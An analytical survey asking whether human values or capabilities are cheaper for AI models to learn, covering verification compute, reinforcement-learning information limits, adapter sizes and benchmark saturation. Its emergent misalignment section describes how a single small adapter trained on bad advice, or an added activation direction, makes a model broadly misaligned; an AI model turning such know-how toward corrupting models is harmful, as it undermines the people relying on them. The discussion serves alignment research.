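A system uses computation to learn a task, to produce an answer and to check one, and the amounts can differ greatly. Finzi and colleagues use the common estimates that training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations and that running it takes about $2N$ per token. By these estimates, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Writing a 500-token answer takes $8 \times 10^{12}$, so training takes about as much computation as writing 90 billion such answers.

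Reading an answer takes the same $2N$ operations per token as writing one. A model that judges an essay in one pass therefore does as much arithmetic as a model that writes it in one pass. Judging takes less computation only when writing a good answer takes long deliberation or many failed attempts.

Millidge thinks that judging something usually takes less computation than producing it, and not only for proofs. People can tell whether an imagined situation would be good without knowing how to bring it about. Millidge adds that many more people criticise outcomes than produce them. This is weak evidence, because the number of critics doesn't show how often they are right.

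### What P and NP say

P is the set of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. NP is the set of those for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check that quickly. One question in NP is whether a road map allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once (a Hamiltonian cycle). With 50 towns, checking a proposed trip takes about 50 look-ups, but there are about 3 × 10⁶² possible trips. Some methods avoid trying them all, but no known method is fast on every large map. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

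Formal proofs fit this pattern well. For the question of whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 lines, the certificate is the proof itself, which a program can check line by line.

But NP guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes". Nobody knows of a kind of short proof that works for every map with no round trip. Questions about safety often have the same form. One poisoning shows that a new pesticide can poison people, but no single observation can show that it never will.

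A plan is also unlike a proof, because reading its steps does not settle whether it will turn out well. Even if every sentence in a proposal for a dam is true, the result may depend on silt, treaties and what farmers downstream do in twenty years. The judge has to predict these things, which is a large part of the planner's work, so judging a plan can take almost as much computation as making one. In chess, finding a winning move takes at most about 30 times as much computation as recognising one, because a typical position allows about 30 moves and a player could check them all.

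Millidge could reply that predicting consequences is a capability, and that the system uses values only to judge the predicted outcome. The argument is much stronger if the work is divided this way. Almost anyone who learns that the dam will leave 10,000 people without water can say that this is bad. However, values then seem to take little computation partly because prediction, which takes much more, now counts as capability.

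The distinction between judging and producing is separate from the one between values and capabilities. Checking a proof is a capability, and writing a letter that comforts a particular widow takes a good grasp of values. A fair test would compare judging letters with judging proofs, and writing letters with writing proofs. The available measurements mostly concern maths, puzzles and facts.

### What language models can check but not produce

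In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used round trips to give an extreme example of the gap. They trained a model with a billion weights to score true round trips above false ones. It did so in 99.3% of new cases but never produced a correct trip. They also proved that this can happen in general when the score is based on how much training has raised an answer's probability. Such a model can check answers perfectly even if its chance of writing a correct one has risen only from one in a trillion to three in a trillion.

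The gap is less stable for plain facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on rewordings of them. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could supply them, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then changed the answers, the models soon gave the new ones when asked but accepted both the old and the new as correct, so they were now worse at checking answers than at giving them. If norms behave like facts, a model retrained on a changed norm might follow the new rule while still accepting the old one.

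Early results suggested that the gap would widen as models grew. According to *Mind the Gap* (2024), small models gained nothing from checking their own answers, while the relative gain for larger ones rose with the logarithm of their pretraining computation. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a different pattern in newer models. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much a checker would help if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer:

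$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}$$

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the solver is right half the time, 95% of accepted answers are right. If the solver is right only 1% of the time, about 15% of accepted answers are right, because the solver produces far more wrong answers. A checker that seems excellent on ordinary problems can therefore accept mostly wrong answers on very hard ones.

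In these tests, strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. They were more likely to accept mistakes that resembled their own reasoning, and they had already done much of the checking while producing their answers. Much of the computation used to produce an answer now goes to checking. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models paused to check themselves in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

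The gain from checking also depended on the subject. Lu and colleagues found that it was larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school maths than for factual questions, where a checker needs the same knowledge as a solver. Values often resemble facts in this respect. Someone who doesn't know that a widow's family observes a period of mourning can't write her a suitable party invitation or notice what is wrong with an unsuitable one.

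### When the checker is the weaker half

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, on difficult open-ended maths problems, three leading models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts on complete university-level proofs, written in ordinary language, with those of expert mathematicians.

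| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved nearly three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120b but caught about the same share of flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 caught far more, 73.3%, or 55.1% if it also had to give the right reason. The columns are not directly comparable, because random guessing would catch half the flawed proofs but prove no problems. The researchers also chose proofs that were hard for an AI checker to judge. Even so, it is clear that being able to write proofs doesn't guarantee being able to check them.

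Better checking took more computation. Kong and colleagues trained a proof checker and ran it eight times on each proof, accepting the proof only if it passed every time. This raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 77% to 85%, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. Monitoring models for safety adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing needs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That is much less computation than the monitored work uses, but the figure doesn't measure how much the monitors miss.

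A judge also has to be better when the system it judges searches harder for high-scoring answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad but gets the judge's highest score. A system that writes ten answers and picks the highest-scoring one will pick a bad answer of this kind about once in 1,000 times, while a system that writes 100,000 will almost always pick one. Millidge acknowledges this danger when a system optimises directly against a much weaker reward model. A judge that needs little computation today may therefore need far more to remain adequate once the system it judges becomes more capable.

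### Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. Levin's measure, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds a charge for it. If program $p$ has length $\ell(p)$ and prints $x$ after $t(p)$ steps, then

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)\}$$

Suppose program A has 100 bits and runs for 2⁸⁰ steps, while program B has 1,000 bits and runs for 2¹⁰.

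| Way of charging | Program A | Program B | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100 | 1,000 | A |
| Levin's measure | 180 | 1,010 | A |
| Length, with a limit of 2⁶⁰ steps | Not allowed | 1,000 | B |
| Length plus one bit per million steps | About 10¹⁸ | About 1,000 | B |
| Time at a billion steps a second | 38 million years | A microsecond | B |

The logarithm makes sense for a learner that searches blindly through all programs. If each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the search time, the search finishes running a program $p$ after about $2^{\ell(p)} \times t(p)$ steps, and the logarithm of that number is $\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)$. It would finish program A after about 2¹⁸⁰ steps and program B after about 2¹⁰¹⁰. But someone who already had both programs and needed the answer today would use B, because it runs faster.

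Levin's measure therefore adds too little for long running times to be useful in the dispute about values. Yudkowsky's imagined machine that re-runs evolution takes 1,800 bits to describe. If it ran for 10⁶⁰ steps, Levin's measure would add only about 200 bits, for a total of 2,000. That is tiny next to the 64 billion bits of a network with 8 billion weights, although only the network could finish running. To find out which target is simpler to learn in practice, a developer needs a measure that limits running time.

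### Structure that a limited observer can find

Finzi and colleagues built such a limit into *epiplexity*, their count of the structure that an observer can extract from data. They consider only programs that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

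The epiplexity is $|P^*|$, the length of that program. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, is the number of bits that still look random to this observer.

An example with invented figures uses 1,000 moral verdicts on stories. The best fast program could be 50 bits long, label any story that mentions a knife as wrong, and leave 900 bits of the verdicts unexplained. A slower program of 300 bits could infer who meant to hurt whom and leave only 200 bits unexplained. An observer with too little time to run the slower program finds 50 bits of structure, which is the verdicts' epiplexity at that time limit. A limit high enough for the slower program raises the epiplexity to 300 bits and shortens the total description from 950 bits to 500.

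Low epiplexity can mean either that the data are simple or that finding their pattern takes more computation than the observer has. For example, encryption software can stretch a short secret key into a long string of digits that looks random. The string is simple by Levin's measure, because a short, fast program produces it from the key. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer without the key, the string is almost all entropy and has almost no structure.

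A chess experiment showed a milder case. Some models read the moves of a game and then the final position, while others read the position first. Working back from the position to the moves was harder, and models with enough computation learned more structure from it. With little computation, the two orders gave about the same result, probably because the models learned only surface patterns.

A small model might find little structure in human values because it had learned only which words usually go with disapproval. Anyone using epiplexity to compare values with capabilities would have to repeat the comparison at several compute budgets, since the order could reverse as the budget grew, and also report the remaining entropy. A rough estimate of epiplexity needs only the loss curve from training, much like excess description length, and a more rigorous one takes two to ten times as long.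 Nobody appears to have compared values with capabilities this way.

### One bit per attempt

Training by reinforcement uses computation very differently from pretraining. In pretraining, a model gets a signal on every token. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong marks, it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a mark worth at most one bit. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in a mark is

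$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A model that almost always fails learns very little from another failure. The result of a pass-or-fail attempt carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in 100 attempts, and 0.01 bits when it succeeds once in 1,000.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide per token. A token provides at most about 16 bits early in pretraining and perhaps 3 bits for most of it. If an attempt at a hard maths problem takes 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, which Ord guesses may take a million tokens, it provides less than one millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes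 that the switch to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works, for example, matters more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. A score that gives partial credit could also carry more than one bit.

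In a July 2026 reply to this kind of argument, Millidge accepted the count but not the conclusion that reinforcement learning should work badly. In practice, a few hundred to a few thousand training steps can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly, and gains can appear within ten steps. Millidge's explanation is that most of the bits in pretraining concern details that don't affect success, while a mark concerns only success. As evidence, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than rewarding success, even though imitation gives the model a signal on every token. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, also thinks Ord's claims may be overstated, because there is little data on scaling up reinforcement learning and its efficiency has probably improved a lot.

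Ord and Millidge agree more than they seem to. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning works only on models that are already strong, because it provides too few bits to teach a language from scratch. So when a model learns something with little compute for reinforcement learning, or from few examples, that is mainly evidence about the pretrained model.

The one-bit limit favors anything that people can judge from a short sample. If someone compares two 500-token answers, the choice provides up to one bit per 1,000 tokens, a thousand times the rate for a million-token task. This advantage depends on the length of the attempt, not its subject. Short arithmetic problems have the same advantage as short moral dilemmas, while it might take years to find out whether career advice was wise.

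### What developers spend

In 2024, post-training could take a tiny share of the computation used to train a model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU hours for post-training out of a total of 2.788 million, or 0.18%. The 5,000 hours covered training on both human preferences and reasoning, but excluded the computation used for the separate reasoning models whose ability DeepSeek transferred to the new one.

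Developers have since begun using far more computation to train models for reasoning and coding. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models entirely to post-training and more reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2.5 model on a pretrained model from Moonshot. According to *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's own post-training and reinforcement learning took 85% of the total computation. Digital Applied reports that post-training an earlier version, Composer 1.5, had already taken more computation than pretraining its underlying model.

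Comparable figures for alignment are hard to find. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computation it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This figure covers one company for one week, and safety work is not the same as training a model on human values. No developer appears to publish a separate figure for the computation used in that training.

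A budget share is a poor measure of difficulty, so such figures don't show that values are easier to learn. The best share for the same task can change with the size of the budget, which means it isn't a property of the task. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. In the simplified mathematical pipeline of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share first rises and then falls as the budget grows.

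Priorities also affect the share. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on the pace of progress, even though coordination would not make values or capabilities harder to learn. The cost of training the finished model also leaves out most of the development effort. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of spending on computation for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

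Developers may stop training a model on a task because it has reached the target score or because more computation no longer helps. A company with 10,000 reliable human judgements and no way to collect more might get all it can from them in an afternoon of training. It would have used very little computation on values, but its model might still give bad advice.

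## Which needs fewer dimensions inside a model?

Millidge's point that reward models are small is about dimensions, which we can count in two ways. The first is to count the directions in a model's activations that carry a concept. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, its activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If crueller text puts the point further along some line, that line is a direction for cruelty. The second way is to count the numbers we have to train to change what the model does. The two counts can differ a lot, since training a single number may shift activations along hundreds of directions.

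### Reading approval off one direction

The score from a reward model's linear head, $w \cdot h + b$, depends only on how far $h$ lies along $w$. For example, if $h$ has two entries, $w$ is (2, 1) and $b$ is 0, the states (3, 1) and (2, 3) both score 7, because the difference between them is at right angles to $w$. In this sense, the head predicts human approval from a single direction.

An ordinary language model chooses each token in a similar way. Its last layer holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and multiplies each list by $h$ to get that token's score. Whether the model ends a sum with "7" or "8" therefore also depends on one direction, the difference between those two tokens' lists. Once the lower layers have computed the answer, a small layer can extract a sum as easily as a moral verdict. Developers also usually train those lower layers along with the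 head, so most of what training changes is outside the head's 4,097 numbers.

Human preferences may also need more than one direction, though still relatively few. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a January 2026 LessWrong post by Gunnar_Zarncke, argues that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution limited human motivation to a few narrow channels. (The calculation that complex values would take 20 billion demonstrations comes from this post.) It quotes a paper that turned preferences into 2,048 possible linear heads and ranked them by how much of the variation each captured. Among the first 100, most of the heads that predicted preferences well came before number 40.

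### One small adapter that makes a model bad

Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence because it concerns what a model does as well as how it scores text. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, sometimes starts to behave badly in general, for instance by arguing that women are inferior. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

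They found that a very small adapter was enough. A rank-1 adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of a column of numbers $b$ and a row $a$:

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

The row detects one pattern in the input. The column is the direction in which the adapter pushes the output when that pattern appears. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while the adapter has 8,192. In Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 billion weights, a single adapter of this kind, with about 19,000 numbers, was enough to make the model broadly misaligned.

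The same researchers then looked for the change inside the model. At each of its 48 layers, they took the average activations during misaligned answers and subtracted the average during aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the activations of the ordinary chat model, at a single middle layer, made up to half of its answers misaligned. They could also remove the direction. If $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $x$ is the list of activations, then

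$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

has no component left along $d$. In a model that nine rank-1 adapters had misaligned, removing one direction cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. That direction came from training on bad medical advice. It also cut misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model that had learned from extreme sports advice, through 336 larger adapters. Evidently the two training runs relied on much the same feature.

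Even so, describing the change as "one direction" oversimplifies it. When the researchers trained a single adapter, its output column had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the direction they had found by subtracting averages. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and its magnitude is typically about 0.014 for two random directions in this model. So two nearly perpendicular directions in the same layer both produced misalignment. Their effects became more alike in later layers, with a similarity of 0.42. In the model with nine adapters, two specialised in bad medical advice and six seemed to produce the general misalignment.

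The direction already worked in the chat model, before any harmful training. This fits a comment by Millidge (beren on LessWrong) that fine-tuning doesn't have to specify human values from scratch because the pretrained model already represents them, so they "merely have to be given primacy". But if training needs only one dimension to make a model better, it may also need only one to make it worse. Soligo et al. (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that narrow harmful training can make a model much worse in general, because the general change fits the training data better than the narrow one.

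### Thirteen numbers for school maths

Morris and colleagues did something similar for a capability, with far fewer numbers. Their method starts from the fact that any weight matrix is a sum of channels. Each channel detects one pattern in the input, multiplies it by a strength, and writes the result along one output direction. An earlier type of adapter trained only the way the strongest $r$ channels mix, which takes $r \times r$ numbers per matrix. TinyLoRA, the new method, needs fewer still:

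$$W' = W + U D \left(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\right) V^{\top}$$

Here $V$ holds the input patterns of the $r$ strongest channels, $D$ their strengths and $U$ their output directions, all of which come from $W$. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random $r \times r$ table. Training adjusts only the $v_i$, which set how much of each table goes into the mix. In the main experiments $r$ was 2, so each table had four entries.

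Many matrices can share one $v$. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 28 layers with seven matrices each, or 196 in total. An adapter with 196 numbers can give each matrix its own number, but with 13 numbers, about 15 matrices have to share each number.

Morris and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and rewarded it only for exactly right answers. Training 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 26 bytes in total, raised its score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six sets of maths questions, including GSM8K. Its average score rose from 40.3% to 53.2% with 196 trained numbers and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion, so training 196 numbers gave 87% of the gain.

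This result doesn't establish that school maths takes only 13 numbers to learn, because the model had already been through instruction training. Its makers may also have pretrained it on similar problems, and models from the Llama family needed about ten times as many numbers to do equally well. The starting score is also uncertain. In the results for the harder training set, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and 13 numbers raise this to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. If the two baselines differ because of the prompt or the way the test extracts answers, much of the larger gain may have come from learning to answer in the right format.

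Format is less likely to explain all of the improvement on the harder tests. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, training 13 numbers raised the score from 30.0% to 54.5%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. If so, the 13 numbers mostly adjust how the model uses skills it already has.

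The number needed depends on the model as well as the task, even on the same tests. In a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths, training 196 numbers produced 29% of the gain from full training, and training 392 produced 70%. Within one family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best score on grade-school maths.

### More ways to count a capability

In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues trained only a random selection of a model's own weights, instead of designing an adapter. Training as few as 10 to 100 weights could close up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. The pattern held across different kinds of task and families of model, so it isn't specific to Qwen or school maths. Like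 program length, the number of weights needed rises steeply with the target score $s$.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) avoided the problem of Qwen's pretraining by using a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion weights. When the model learned maths by reinforcement, training rank-1 adapters on all its matrices, about 3 million numbers, worked as well as training every weight. *LoRA Without Regret* had predicted this because about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield at most 320,000 bits, at one bit per attempt, and 3 million numbers can easily store that. So 3 million is a loose upper limit on how many numbers are needed, and a much smaller adapter might have done as well.

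*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what the extra numbers do. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning, token by token. The trained model preferred a different token at only 1–4% of positions, mostly where the original model had been unsure, and its choice was almost always among the original's top five. Making just those substitutions in the original model's answers reproduced the trained model's score exactly, while random substitutions didn't help. An adapter containing 0.27–0.49% of the model's weights could reproduce the gain after training on 100 problems. For a model with 7 billion weights, that means around 20 million numbers, over a million times as many as Morris and colleagues needed, though Akgül and colleagues call it low-dimensional.

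| What changed | Starting model | Numbers trained | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers became broadly misaligned | Qwen2.5-14B, chat version | About 19,000 | Supervised |
| GSM8K score rose from 76% to 91% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | Reinforcement |
| GSM8K score rose from 76% to 83% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | Supervised |
| Model made 87% of the possible gain on six maths tests | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | Reinforcement |
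| Model matched full training on maths | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | About 3 million | Reinforcement |

The table's figures of 13 dimensions for maths and 19,000 for morals aren't a fair comparison. The misalignment experiments used supervised training, which Morris and colleagues found needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to reach the same maths score. That alone could account for most of the difference. Also, no one tried to shrink the misalignment adapter as far as TinyLoRA allows.

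A fair test would use the same model, adapter type and training method for values and capabilities. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for right answers in one run and for matching a panel's moral verdicts in another, and each score could then be plotted against the number of trained parameters. The test would also have to fix the precision of those parameters, because a single number with enough digits can encode any amount of information. Precision mattered even at the sizes Morris and colleagues used. For the same total number of bits, they got better results from fewer 32-bit parameters than from more 16-bit ones. Nobody seems to have run such a test comparing values with capabilities.

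### The elephant objection

A commenter on Gunnar_Zarncke's post thought the misalignment results showed that values are low-dimensional. If one or a few directions control everything from bad code to support for Hitler, the commenter argued, then the model's understanding of morality must occupy a very small part of the space.

Another commenter objected that a model probably also has just one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but that doesn't mean one could explain elephants to an alien with a single 16-bit number. The numbers that make up a direction are meaningful only within a model that has already learned what elephants, or goodness, are. The commenter added that the number of directions is also the wrong measure for predicting how many examples a mind needs to learn about goodness.

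The objection seems right, and single directions are common. Researchers have found them for whether a statement is true, latitude and longitude, a person's year of birth, and the state of an Othello board. If having a single direction made a concept simple, all of these would be as simple as goodness.

It isn't clear how to count the dimensions a model uses for a concept. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that a model could have a thousand features for different animals inside a space of only fifty dimensions, if each animal is a different mixture of attributes such as size and furriness. One could then count either a thousand directions for animals or fifty. "Good" may likewise be a mixture of attributes such as kindness, honesty and fairness, in which case someone who finds one direction for it has learned little about how many attributes it combines.

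The first commenter admitted to being "a bit glib" and moved the argument from the direction to the weights that use it. On this view, a model's concept of goodness consists of the connections between that direction and everything else the model has learned. The space these connections take up is limited, since even a model with 8 billion weights has a decent grasp of goodness. But that model's 64 billion bits are an equally good upper limit for every other concept in it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* suggests that the limit could be lower, since even a Llama model with a billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time after harmful training.

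### Counting the weights behind a direction

The commenter's first proposal is to measure what fraction of a model's weights deal with goodness. One could start by counting the weights that directly multiply the goodness direction, but this count depends only on the shape of the network, so it would be the same for a direction that represents elephants or one picked at random. In Llama 3.1 8B, if one rotates the axes so that the direction becomes one of them, the count is about 35,000 weights in each of the 32 layers, or 1.1 million in all.

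A more useful measurement would remove or blur weights until the model's moral verdicts changed. The test cases would need to be demanding, because easy ones could make moral judgment seem to need much less of the model than it does. Bushnaq suspects that one could destroy 95% of the circuits in GPT-4 without changing its output very much, because the remaining 5% might still get many of the most common cases roughly right.

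One would also have to decide how to count shared knowledge. Knowledge about mortgages helps a model both condemn a fraudulent one and fill in a loan application. Counting only the weights used for moral judgement and nothing else would show how much values add to the rest of the model, much like a conditional description length. Counting every weight that moral judgement relies on would come closer to the size of values on their own, but might include most of the model. A comparison with capabilities would require both counts for a capability such as programming too.

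### Counting the components of moral judgement

The other proposal is to rate many actions and apply principal component analysis, which finds the patterns, called components, that explain the most variation in a table of numbers. The commenter expects the first component to be general goodness and later ones to be subtler, with a small number, perhaps fewer than ten, explaining most of the variation.

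The answer depends on what goes into the table. Suppose each row is a person, each column is an action, and 1,000 people give identical verdicts on 1,000 actions. A single component explains the whole table, whatever the verdicts are. But if the verdicts follow no pattern, writing them down still takes 1,000 bits, as it did for the bicycle owners. With people as rows, the analysis measures how many ways people differ, which may be few even when their verdicts are very complicated.

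A table could instead hold a model's activations for each action, which would better show how the model represents them. The choice of actions would then matter a great deal, because a cut-off at 95% of the variation would probably leave out anything as rare as the rule about whom to treat first after a disaster. The same cut-off can also include many components that hardly matter. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* quotes a study of preference training in which four components held only about 15% of the variation but reproduced nearly the whole effect of the training.

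This kind of analysis makes capabilities look simple too. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they identify as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained a high proportion of the differences between models. That doesn't mean a programmer could build a reasoning system by choosing three numbers, and a short list of moral components would call for the same caution.

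Zarncke's test doesn't require looking inside a model. People choose between pairs of options that involve values, and a predictor uses their first $N$ choices to predict later ones. The test measures when additional choices stop improving the predictions. With about ten dimensions, Zarncke expects the improvement to level off at around 150 comparisons. Finding out whether this is specific to values would require repeating the test with choices that call for a skill, such as judging which of two programs is better written. The result would also depend on the predictor. A pretrained model would already have learned most of what people agree on, so an early levelling-off would mainly show how little each person departs from the average. A predictor without pretraining wouldn't have learned this beforehand, but it couldn't read the questions.

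## Which is mastered first, by children and on benchmarks?

Order of mastery seems the easiest measure to apply, because it only requires recording the age or date at which a learner reaches the target score. Millidge's example was that young children know what they want well before they can make it happen.

An AI system has to learn what *other* people want, so a closer parallel would be a child working out what its sister wants or which people behave well. Psychologists have tested whether infants judge how others treat each other, with mixed results.

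### Infants and helpful puppets

*The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the best-known experiment, from 2007. A puppet tried to climb a steep hill and failed. One puppet then bumped it up the hill, and another bumped it down. Infants of 6 and 10 months watched these scenes repeatedly, and most then reached for the helper rather than the hinderer. They also preferred the helper to a neutral puppet, and the neutral puppet to the hinderer.

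*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers a simpler explanation, that infants like any puppet they associate with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin replied with experiments that set bouncing against social cues and concluded that the preference depends on whether the climber looks towards its goal.

Other laboratories have had trouble finding the preference. In a 2011 study with a toy box, 75% of 9-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) failed twice to reproduce this in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. A result that low would turn up in about one study in 500 if 75% of infants preferred helpers, but in about one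 in six if 60% did. So infants may well prefer helpers, but probably less strongly than the early studies suggested.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference for helpers, by measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. But the infants had difficulty with puppets that, like most people, helped on one occasion and hindered on another.

Even the original results would give Millidge only limited support. Infants showed their preference by reaching for a puppet, so they could already get some of what they wanted. Preferring a helpful puppet is also a very low target score for values, so it seems unfair to compare it with a high target score for capabilities, such as running a household. Few people would trust a ten-year-old with a harder value judgment, such as whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth.

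### What makes a benchmark saturate

For AI systems, the usual evidence about order of mastery is the date at which a benchmark saturates. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the point at which scores no longer reliably separate the top models and are close to the highest that any model has reached. They calculate an index from the best score $a_1$, the fifth-best score $a_5$ and the number of test items $n$:

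$$\text{index} = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = (a_1 - a_5)\Big/\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1) + a_5(1-a_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

$R$ compares the gap between the two models' scores with the gap that chance might produce. Akhtar and colleagues use $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$ so that very large tests don't dominate. On a test with 1,000 items, scores of 93% and 90% give an index of 0.83, which counts as high. But scores of 33% and 30% give 0.94, although both models get most items wrong. A high index therefore doesn't show by itself that models have mastered the test, and Akhtar and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

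Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Keeping test items private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks did so.

The date also depends on how hard the items are, how often a guess succeeds, how reliable the answer key is and whether the answers have leaked. A standard model of test scores, which Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, use in its simplest form, shows how much these matter. Let $q$ be a model's skill, $b$ the difficulty of an item and $g$ the chance of guessing the answer. The probability of a right answer is

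$$g + \frac{1 - g}{1 + e^{-(q - b)}}$$

The simplest form leaves out guessing, so $g$ is 0. Suppose skill starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year, and the target score $s$ is 90%.

| Test of the same skill | Highest possible score | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items ($b = 0$), four choices | 100% | 1.9 |
| Hard items ($b = 3$), no choices | 100% | 5.2 |
| Hard items, half the answers leaked | 100% | 4.4 |
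| Easy items, yes or no, 12% of the answer key wrong | 88% | Never |

Models reach 90% on the easy test more than three years before they reach it on the hard one, though both tests measure the same skill. Difficulty accounts for three years of the gap and guessing for about four months. If half the answers have leaked and a model has memorised them, it needs to get only 80% of the others right, so it reaches 90% ten months sooner. If 12% of a yes-or-no answer key is wrong, even a perfect judge scores 88% and never reaches 90%. These dates would be the same whether the skill was arithmetic or moral judgement.

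In practice, the answer key for a test of values often comes from people's verdicts, and this can make the test saturate early. If the majority of a panel decides whether an act is wrong, at least half the panel is right about every item by definition. No item can then be one that nearly everybody gets wrong. Maths has no such limit. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, includes some that even winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, find challenging, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*

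Disagreement between people has the opposite effect. If a panel splits 70 to 30 on a dilemma and the answer key records one randomly chosen member's verdict, the best strategy is to side with the majority, which succeeds only 70% of the time. On a test full of such dilemmas, a model would never reach 90%, however well it understood people.

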